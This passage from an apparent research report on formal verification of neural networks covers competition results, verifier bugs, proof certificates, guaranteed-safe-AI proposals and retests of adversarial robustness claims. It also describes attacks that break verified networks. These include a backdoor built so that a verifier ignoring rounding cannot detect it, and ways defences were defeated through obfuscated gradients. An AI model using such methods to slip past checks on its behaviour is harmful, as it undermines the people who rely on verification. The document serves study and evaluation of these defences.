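Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The researchers checked ten properties. One requires the score for "no action needed" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

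These networks have only five inputs, whereas image classifiers have thousands. In 2019 Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake reported exact results for image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLU units. They translated each question into a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient commercial solvers already existed. Verifiers then scaled further by using graphics processors. α,β-CROWN first won the field's annual competition in 2021 and has won every year since.

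In 2022 the competition added a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It is the largest network in the competition, about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Some of the benchmark's tasks allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per task, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. But when only one pixel can change, the network's behavior can vary little, however many parameters it has.

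The leading tool is also getting faster on problems it could already handle. In 2025 its developers reported a method for discarding parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. The method cut total running time by more than half on some control problems.

### The annual competition

A 2019 workshop led to the annual competition, VNN-COMP, which began in 2020 according to its website. Before then, tools used their own formats for networks and properties, which made comparison slow. Entrants now receive every network in the ONNX format and every property in the VNN-LIB format. The 2026 edition introduced a new version of VNN-LIB that can express properties of several networks at once, for instance that one network never differs too much from another.

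Anyone may propose a benchmark for VNN-COMP, and the entrants vote on the proposals. Those that at least half of the entrants support enter the regular track, and the rest go into the extended track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that teams chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This stops teams from tuning their tools to the exact tasks, although they can still tune them for each benchmark.

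The equal-cost rule lets each team choose between a rented machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. The penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer can decide a ranking. On a 2026 benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 tasks correctly, which earned 9,630 points, but it lost 12,900 points for 86 wrong answers and so scored zero. NeuralSAT came eighth in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, but those places do not measure how good its underlying method was.

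| Edition | Teams that submitted tools | Regular benchmarks | Extended benchmarks | First three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2025 | 8 (one withdrew) | 16 | 9 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 11 (with 13 tools) | 24 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

The seventh edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, had 3,373 tasks in its regular track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The newcomer Vibecheck settled 3,108 (92%).

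Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also one of the competition's organisers, had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. Vibecheck largely combines techniques that other teams had already published, though its developers describe its method for handling cases as "maybe new". The result shows that two people with an AI system can now nearly catch up with a tool that several universities have developed for years, but it doesn't yet show that AI advances the state of the art faster. Still, a forecaster who extrapolates from the pace of 2017 to 2025 is assuming that people will keep writing most of the code.

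### Why yearly scores cannot be compared

The winning total was 2,344 points in 2026. It could not have exceeded 1,600 in 2025, because there were 16 regular benchmarks, each worth at most 100 points. Even the average score per benchmark is a poor measure of progress. The best tool on each benchmark automatically gets 100, so the scores could stay the same if every tool became twice as good. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 100 both on a set of particularly hard image classifiers, where it settled 63% of the tasks, and on ACAS Xu, where it settled all of them.

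The tasks change too, and some designers choose them for their difficulty. Before building the set of hard image classifiers, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. Kaulen then drew 30% of the benchmark from the tasks that timed out. A low success rate on the benchmark therefore doesn't show how often verifiers fail on such networks in general. Other benchmarks leave out tasks that plain CROWN can prove. Benchmarks also move between tracks, as VGG-16 did when it entered the regular track in 2026.

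The competition rules have also changed. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers no longer gave extra points for speed and had raised the penalty for wrong answers since 2022. In 2026 they tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier editions had accepted inputs that violated a task's constraints by a tiny margin, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct.

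Teams could choose from the same machines each year from 2024 to 2026. But PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026, so even a single tool's results over time reflect both better software and different hardware. The organisers want to add scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, implicitly acknowledging that the present ones don't do this well.

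ACAS Xu is the best fixed benchmark available. Its 45 networks and ten properties, which together make 186 tasks, have stayed the same since 2017. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per task. α,β-CROWN's published run times on the first few dozen tasks are mostly around two seconds. Going from one day to two seconds is a speed-up of about 43,000 times, but faster hardware accounts for part of any such gain, and no one has compared the runs task by task.

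This fixed benchmark can show little further progress, however. Nine of the 13 tools settled at least 95% of ACAS Xu, and α,β-CROWN settled every task on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On tasks already settled, further progress can appear only in run times.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that Kaulen wrote as a baseline, offers another way to measure progress. It searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries CROWN and α-CROWN once without splitting into cases. These bounding methods date from 2018 and 2021, so its results roughly show how older techniques perform on current tasks. In the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's 1,182, but reported only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

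On this evidence, older methods could already find flaws fairly easily, and the large gain has been in proving that no flaw exists. The comparison probably exaggerates that gain, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor and some benchmark designers had removed the tasks that CROWN could prove. SuperSimple also gave 14 wrong answers, all on the benchmark of translated logic puzzles.

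### Networks that control machines

VNN-COMP mostly tests verifiers on a single pass through a network. A network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each action it chooses affects the vehicle state it reads next. To prove that the vehicle never leaves its lane, a verifier must compute, for each step, a set containing every state the vehicle could reach. It computes each set from the previous one, so any excess width compounds. If each step makes the set 5% wider than necessary, it is more than 11 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps.

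Researchers test such systems in a category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifying machines and other physical systems. The category had four tools and 12 problems in 2026, compared with five tools a year earlier. Sasaki and colleagues, who wrote the category's 2026 report, caution that the teams had to compromise on which problems to use, and that these may suit some tools better than others. They published the code so that outsiders can repeat the runs.

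The number of tools is too small and varies too much to show a trend. Forecast questions about controllers should instead name a system, a set of starting states and a length of time, because a proof for ten steps is much easier than one for a thousand. The two competitions have begun to overlap. VNN-COMP 2026 had a new benchmark of 50 tasks on cruise control for cars, and α,β-CROWN settled them all.

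### Proofs about transformers

Modern language models are transformers, networks built around attention heads. A head gives each earlier position in the text a score and then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention head is harder to bound than a ReLU unit. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax is curved, so the verifier can't divide it into a few straight pieces.

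The competition's transformer benchmark, which dates from 2023, shows how far this limits verifiers. Its two networks classify small colour photographs and have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The task is to prove robustness to changes of up to 1/255, an eighth of the limit in the cat example. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 such properties within 100 seconds each. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed nearly all tasks with counterexamples, so the benchmark would be unlikely to expose a false proof. The safer figure is 123 until someone checks ACT's proofs independently.

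Several groups are working on tighter bounds for attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks exact bounds for softmax, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines its approximations in steps. A proof can depend on the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the first is always the largest.

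Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They tested whether an attention head keeps giving its highest weight to the same word when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. They did not try to prove anything about the text the model produces. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated words, and the two seemed to do the same job on unchanged sentences. On 60 sentences, with changes of up to 0.0005 in every number, the team certified the behaviour of one head every time and that of the other only 1.7% of the time.

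The certified regions are very small. By the team's estimate, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment, so the proof doesn't cover replacing a single word. For results spanning several layers, the method also relies on an error estimate from samples, which the team multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search found no counterexample in 450 checks. This is good evidence but not a proof for every input in the set, so whether it counts as one in a forecast depends on the resolution criteria. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for failures suggested that the property being checked might hold in up to 90.9% of cases.

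Other recent work obtains results about parts of a network instead of the whole. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) analyses one attention head at a time (GPT-2 small has 144), and only a single direction of its output. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use verifiers to bound how far an interpretable replacement for a layer can deviate from the original. They treat each layer separately and estimate the range of inputs that reaches it, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. A guarantee about the whole model would require propagating the bounds from layer to layer, which loosens them.

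### The remaining gap

The table lists the main steps by year. For the competition benchmarks, it gives the year each benchmark first appeared and the best result from 2026, excluding ACT's unchecked proofs.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Property | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu, with Reluplex | 13,000 | Correct turn advice in set situations | Seconds to days; some runs unfinished |
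| 2022 | Image classifiers for 100 or 200 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes | 100 seconds each; 80% and 89% settled |
| 2022 | VGG-16 | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes each on average; 18 of 18 proved |
| 2023 | Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 | 100 seconds each; 123 of 200 proved |
| 2026 | ACAS Xu, with current tools | 13,000 | Same as in 2017 | 116 seconds each; 186 of 186 settled |
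| 2026 | GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Attention stays on the same word | 45 minutes each; 41.1% certified, using a sampled error estimate |

The companies behind the strongest language models do not publish the models' sizes, but some developers of open models do. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, or nearly four orders of magnitude more. For transformers with a full proof about the output, the fair comparison is with the 76,000-parameter image classifier, which is about seven orders of magnitude smaller than Moonshot's model. Counting GPT-2 medium would reduce that gap to about three and a half orders of magnitude, but its result is a sampled estimate and concerns the model's attention instead of its output.

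Memory alone is a serious obstacle. At the usual precision for verification, a trillion parameters take up four terabytes, which would fill about 170 of the graphics cards that competition entrants can rent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading a verifier over two cards. Dividing the calculation halved peak memory but required interval bounds in places, and on a six-layer network the results were hundreds of units looser. Dividing only the storage left the bounds identical and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. Once case splitting began, however, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons took up more memory than the network's parameters, so storing the parameters more efficiently solves only part of the problem.

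Extrapolating from network size would have badly misled a forecaster. Between 2017 and 2022 the largest network in this record grew from 13,000 to 138 million parameters, or about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Someone who extended that trend in 2022 would have expected proofs about trillion-parameter networks by 2027. As of 2026, VGG-16 is still the largest network in the competition, and the most visible gains have been in speed, the number of capable tools and the range of properties those tools can express. Full proofs about transformers start from a much smaller base, and forecasters have only a few years of results to estimate their growth from.

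## Why a verified result can still be wrong or too narrow

Larger networks and faster tools matter to a forecaster only if "verified" means what it seems to mean. The verifier can have bugs, the network it analysed may differ from the one in use, and the property it proved may leave out the harm people worry about.

### Verifiers with bugs

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished entry by a single developer, gave 955 wrong answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The other 12 tools gave about 24,300 definite answers, and the organisers marked 180 of them (0.7%) wrong. That count includes faulty counterexamples, which are penalised but pose no safety risk, and omits any false proofs that no rival tool or planted counterexample exposed.

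A false result can go undetected throughout a competition. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported proofs for all 200 tasks in a benchmark of small image transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 79. No entrant found a counterexample, so Marabou got full marks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) notes that a soundness problem was discovered afterwards and attributes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that Marabou uses.

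In 2026, ACT scored 200 out of 200 on the same benchmark. Ladner and colleagues do not call this result wrong, and ACT compares sampled runs with its own bounds to catch this kind of mistake. But ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and Marabou's perfect score on these tasks was false. Both are reasons to wait for an independent check of ACT's result.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to expose false proofs without relying on rival tools. They trained 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The training objective rewarded a network for mislabelling a chosen input by a narrow margin and for resisting attack everywhere else nearby. The team kept only the counterexamples that strong automated attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. Because each of these tasks has a known counterexample, any tool that reports a proof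 for one must be wrong.

α,β-CROWN reported ten such proofs with one of its two ways of splitting cases, and NeuralSAT also reported ten. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, though neither could handle the transformers. All ten of α,β-CROWN's errors came from two networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces blocks of values with their means. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute bounds with the same software library, which gave wrong bounds without warning unless the blocks sat exactly side by side. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

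Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. The errors also cluster, as α,β-CROWN reported no false proof on the other 24 networks. A forecaster therefore learns more from whether people have already tested a tool on the relevant type of layer than from its overall error rate.

### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. At the common 32-bit precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 comes to 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 comes to 1.

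Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such discrepancies into an attack. They took an ordinary trained network and searched for inputs that break a robustness property that a complete verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's behaviour. A verifier that ignores rounding cannot detect this backdoor, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). As the sum above suggests, an attacker could build in a quantity that is always 1 in the proof but sometimes 0 on the machine.

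Rounding can also cause errors without an attacker. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples were accepted and more reported proofs therefore counted as errors. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds and whose developer describes those verdicts as unsound. Without SobolBox, the count still rose from 7 to 58. For 2026 the organisers set the software versions used for checking, which makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that these verdicts still depend on the implementation.

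### Proof certificates

A verifier can write out a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. For the toy sum y = z₁ + z₂, the certificate would list the proof's three cases and the inequalities that rule out a violation in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. The checker is simple enough that researchers can hope to prove it correct, which is not feasible for a verifier built for speed.

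The main cost is size, since the certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier closed. Most computer scientists also expect that some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof at all. (Short proofs for all of them would imply that NP equals its mirror class, coNP.)

Exact checking is also slow. Marabou produces certificates for several kinds of network, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic. Other researchers wrote a checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language designed for proofs about programs, but it ran more slowly. Each certificate scheme also works only with a particular verifier. Even so, a certificate that outsiders have checked should count for much more than a tool's verdict alone.

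### The network analysed and the network in use

A certificate applies only to the file the verifier checked. Verifiers usually read networks in the ONNX format, and developers have to convert their own network into it, often by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the file and the running program the "implementation gap".

ONNX does not fix the order in which a computer adds numbers, and parallel processors can change that order from run to run. Some software also picks whichever algorithm is fastest at the time or merges neighbouring layers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which repeating a training run on another platform changed accuracy by 2.9%, and another in which the whole image pipeline, including camera noise, changed it by 6%. Both figures are far larger than the 0.32-point gain in certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues announced, though neither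 measures how often a proof fails.

Developers often compress a network's numbers to 8-bit integers to save memory. A proof about the original network does not apply to the compressed version, and integer networks need different verification methods. Ordinary software verifiers could in principle analyse the code that actually runs, but they scale poorly to code of that size.

The network is also usually one part of a larger program. Proving that program safe requires showing that the network has its property, that the property gives the right behaviour once other code has translated real objects into numbers and back, and that this behaviour makes the whole program safe. The translation is easy to get wrong. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier will typically check every value in between, and may report a counterexample at 0.97 that can never occur. A more serious error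 is a translation that omits inputs the system will receive, because the proof is then too narrow.

Cordeiro and colleagues found no tool with all five features they consider necessary, and some leading tools had none of them. The field has since made progress on one of their complaints by adding a formal grammar to the 2026 version of the VNN-LIB property format.

### What the property leaves out

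A correct proof about the right network can still prove something trivial. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests image classifiers for indoor robots against camera movement, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 tasks, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so the headline "Verified against camera movement" would be accurate but very misleading.

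The sentence-classifier benchmark is more relevant to worries about chatbots. One of its two networks deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other with medical questions. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30. They then made variants of each sentence, with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box containing all of them.

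α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers every point in its box, including many that correspond to no sentence. A paraphrase that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, and no proof covers the language model that produced the numbers.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, there is no mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in use. Researchers therefore verify small regions around known examples instead. Advice that harms its reader has no mathematical definition either, so a proof about small pixel changes is not evidence about whether a network will deceive, manipulate or help with a crime, however large the network is.

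A proof about a physical system also needs a model of the world. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 tasks, but its 68 proofs of stability hold only for the model, and somebody still has to measure how closely real drones match it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose making this dependence on models explicit and building on it. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for systems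 that could cause a catastrophe, and that other safety-critical fields already expect quantitative guarantees.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a related programme, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper" that checks what another AI system proposes to do in a defined setting, such as an energy network. The proof has to cover only the proposal, which may be a plan or a fairly small control program, and not the trillion-parameter model that made it. Forecasts based on the size of verified networks therefore don't apply directly to Safeguarded AI.

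The 2026 competition results give a rough idea of how far the necessary tools have come. Verifiers can handle small controllers with a few inputs in simple models of their surroundings. An energy network has far more parts, and a model of it would have to include how people and companies respond.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it. One proposal is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Specifying "dangerous" would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body, which biologists are far from being able to do. Dickson doubts that more capable AI would help much, because we lack good models and precise measurements of the world. A guarantee about a physical machine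 would also require continual inspection, since somebody could alter the machine.

David Manheim answered sceptics of provable safety the same year in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He argued that engineers can prove a car will not cause a collision if certain assumptions hold, for instance about its sensors and brakes, and then test those assumptions separately. The proof is useful because it narrows down where the remaining risk lies.

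Manheim's reply works best where engineers already have good models, as they do for braking distances. It is much weaker for Dickson's biological example, or for persuasion, where nobody has a model to put in the assumptions. A forecaster who reads that a system has a safety guarantee should look for the world model first, because it determines how much the guarantee covers.

### Turning explanations into proofs

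Interpretability might reduce the computation a proof needs. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The crudest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, of which there are 16.8 million, but lists of ten numbers have more than 10^18 possibilities. A researcher who understands how the model finds the largest number can replace most of those runs with a short calculation.

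"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies and compares their length with the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model works, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. A compact proof is therefore a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague or mistaken explanation gives a weak guarantee.

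The work by Gross and colleagues also exposed the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models, which they call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation of a network leaves small residues in its numbers that follow no known pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and the worst cases add up. The problem affected even their one-layer models, and a large language model has dozens of layers.

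Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, next studied networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group (*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, 2024). Their proof took 30% of the time needed to try every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee, so the result is good evidence that their explanation is better. But it is discouraging evidence about scale, because saving 70% of the time on a toy task is far from the exponential savings that language models would require.

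### Do AI-written proofs break the trend?

AI systems now write proofs of research-level mathematics that a program such as Lean can check line by line. Whether proofs about AI systems will soon follow, and how far this makes a trend from 2017 to 2025 obsolete, depend on what was limiting verification.

Proving clearly takes much less labour than it used to. The best evidence within the field is Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier that came second with no recorded errors. AI systems should also be able to write certificate checkers and prove them correct, which used to take specialists years. The probabilities we assign to tools being sound, and to proofs for ordinary software, should therefore rise considerably.

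The computation needed has not fallen as the cost of labour has. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties of VGG-16 and 111 of the 200 for small image transformers, slightly fewer than α,β-CROWN on both, so cheap labour nearly matched the best existing results but did not improve on them. In Kaulen's run of 60,000 image-classifier tasks, the 5% that timed out used about 35 days of machine time without reaching a verdict. Widening one CIFAR-10 network raised its timeouts from 658 to 1,433 per 10,000 tasks at a perturbation size of 2/255, but made practically no difference at 8/255.

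A proof of a few pages can cover infinitely many cases because mathematicians, or now machines, have found structure that the cases share. Nobody has found comparable structure in most of a large network. AI systems could search for it, and compact proofs are the most plausible way for cheap AI labour to also reduce the computation that verification requires. Whether this search succeeds depends on how much of a trained network lacks such structure, which greater skill in proving can't change.

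Specification is the part of verification that has changed least. A mathematical conjecture is usually a short statement whose meaning experts agree on. An AI system can draft a formal definition of "harmful advice" in seconds, but people still have to judge whether it captures what they mean, and Lean cannot check that.

A forecaster can treat these points separately by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave a 30% chance that anyone would do the proof work for a large model by some date, a 10% chance that the computation would then be feasible, and a 20% chance that the property would then be one that matters for safety. The product is 0.6%. If AI raises the first number to 90%, the forecast triples to 1.8%. It should rise further only if AI labour also raises the other two numbers. The clearest sign of that would be a full, independently checked proof about the output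 of a transformer many times larger than the 76,000-parameter classifier, for a property at least as demanding.

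## How claims of robustness fared when others retested them

Most networks come without any proof, and their developers report robust accuracy instead. These are the easiest safety claims to check numerically, because other people can attack the same network within the same limits and compare their percentage with the published one.

Robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the first one failed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a verifier may run out of time before proving that a safe picture is safe.

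### Why the developers' own tests were too weak

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences (methods of making a network harder to fool) from papers accepted at the ICLR conference that year. They covered the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, except two that offered proofs. Six of the defences failed completely and one failed in part.

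One of the failed networks had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under attack, which the retest cut to zero. Its developers had considered a stronger test but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Another defence re-encodes each colour value before the network processes it, and its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% with the developers' attack, but their own attack cut the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of a similar network without the re-encoding.

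An attack usually calculates how the network's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then uses that slope to find changes that cause a mistake. Each of the seven defences made the slope jagged, random or vanishingly small, so the developers' searches failed to find changes that could still fool the network.

Both defences that held up used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right label for each altered picture. One became the standard that later researchers built on. The developers of the other had claimed only about 16% accuracy, for changes half as large, so there was little to refute. One of the seven failures is debatable because its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had never intended it as a defence. If it is excluded, six of eight defences failed.

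Developers responded to results like these by testing new defences with attacks designed for them. Almost none did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen defences from three major conferences and defeated every one. One network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defence, reported to detect 71.4% of altered pictures, detected none in the retest.

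Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to do this. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence, with little thought about how their own differed. Others had stopped searching too soon. A retest can also be wrong, so it is reassuring that the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences accepted that the attacks worked. The developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

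Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but this isn't a base rate, because they chose each defence to illustrate a different idea and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They did report on every defence they had picked at the start, so they didn't leave out any that held up.

Together the two studies cover 22 peer-reviewed defences, and 20 of them failed at least in part. Reviewers had little chance of noticing this without rerunning the experiments. The developers also had a much harder task than their critics, because they would have to rule out every possible attack, while a critic needs only one that succeeds. Developers have usually spent months hoping that their defence works, too.

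### One test for every network

Tailoring an attack to each defence takes expert time, so this approach can't be used to retest a large sample of defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on any network. The network is counted as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

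Researchers ran the same attack on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported for 48 of them. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used their own attack, which needed far more computation. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Networks that behave randomly did worse, with seven of nine losing more than 10 points.

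Twenty-five of the 49 networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures and had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the same limit as in the cat example. The table lists eight of them by training method, along with the average for all 25.

| Training method | Conference | Reported | Retested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled pictures | NeurIPS 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Local linearisation | NeurIPS 2019 | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
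| Standard adversarial training | ICLR 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Changed loss function | ICLR 2020 | 55.0% | 43.48% | −11.52 |
| Feature scattering | NeurIPS 2019 | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | ICCV 2019 | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| Restricted hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 32.32% | 0.28% | −32.04 |
| Jacobian regularisation | ICLR 2020 | 15.5% | 0.26% | −15.24 |
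| Average of all 25 | | 49.6% | 38.1% | −11.5 |

Hardly any of the 25 networks lost close to the average of 11.5 points. Sixteen lost less than 6 points, with an average of 3.0, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40, with an average of 26.5. The median loss was 4.0. A forecaster who subtracts 11.5 points from every announced result will usually overestimate the loss and sometimes greatly underestimate it.

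The highest reported scores fell the most on retesting, with four of the top five networks losing at least 24 points. Most of the error came from weak original tests rather than luck, although regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. Claims of improvement over an earlier method held up only moderately well. Of the sixteen networks with higher reported scores than the one with standard adversarial training, nine still beat it on the retest.

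Seven of the nine networks that collapsed came from papers that major conferences had accepted. The true record may be somewhat worse than these numbers, because several teams didn't answer Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a network, and teams with a fragile result have less reason to share it.

### How a public leaderboard changed later claims

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. To be listed, developers must publish a paper and hand over the trained network. The organisers run the test themselves, though they sometimes temporarily list a developer's own AutoAttack score, marked as unverified. They exclude networks that behave randomly, have zero gradients with respect to their inputs, or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these features tend to make attacks fail without making the network robust.

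AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so the organisers invite stronger attacks from outside and list the lowest score anyone has found next to each AutoAttack score. The developers of one early entry reported a score of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running one of the four attacks more often reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for networks that show the same symptom.

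Scores on the RobustBench leaderboard have been far more stable than the earlier self-reported ones. A copy from April 2026 lists 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Stronger attacks have lowered the scores of four by more than one point, and none of the other 94 by as much as half a point. These figures overstate how safe the scores are, because the leaderboard doesn't record how many people have tried to lower each one, and its entry rules exclude the types of defence that failed most often.

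Three of the four entries whose scores fell were add-ons to a network already on the leaderboard. Each add-on improved on the original network's score under AutoAttack, the standard test, but scored below the original under a stronger attack. One scored 75.28% at first, which would have been the record, but ended at 73.10%, compared with 73.71% for the network it modified. A sudden gain from a component added after training is therefore a reason for suspicion, even when measured with the standard test.

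The next table shows the best score by publication year, using the lowest score anyone has found for each paper. It also shows certified accuracies for the same pictures and the same size of change.

| Year | Best robust accuracy to date | Certified accuracy of notable networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – |
| 2019 | 59.53% | – |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 32.24% (ReLU network) |
| 2021 | 66.56% | – |
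| 2022 | 66.56% | 40.39% (SortNet) |
| 2023 | 71.07% | – |
| 2024 | 73.71% | – |
| 2026 | 73.71% | 35.84% (ReLU network) |

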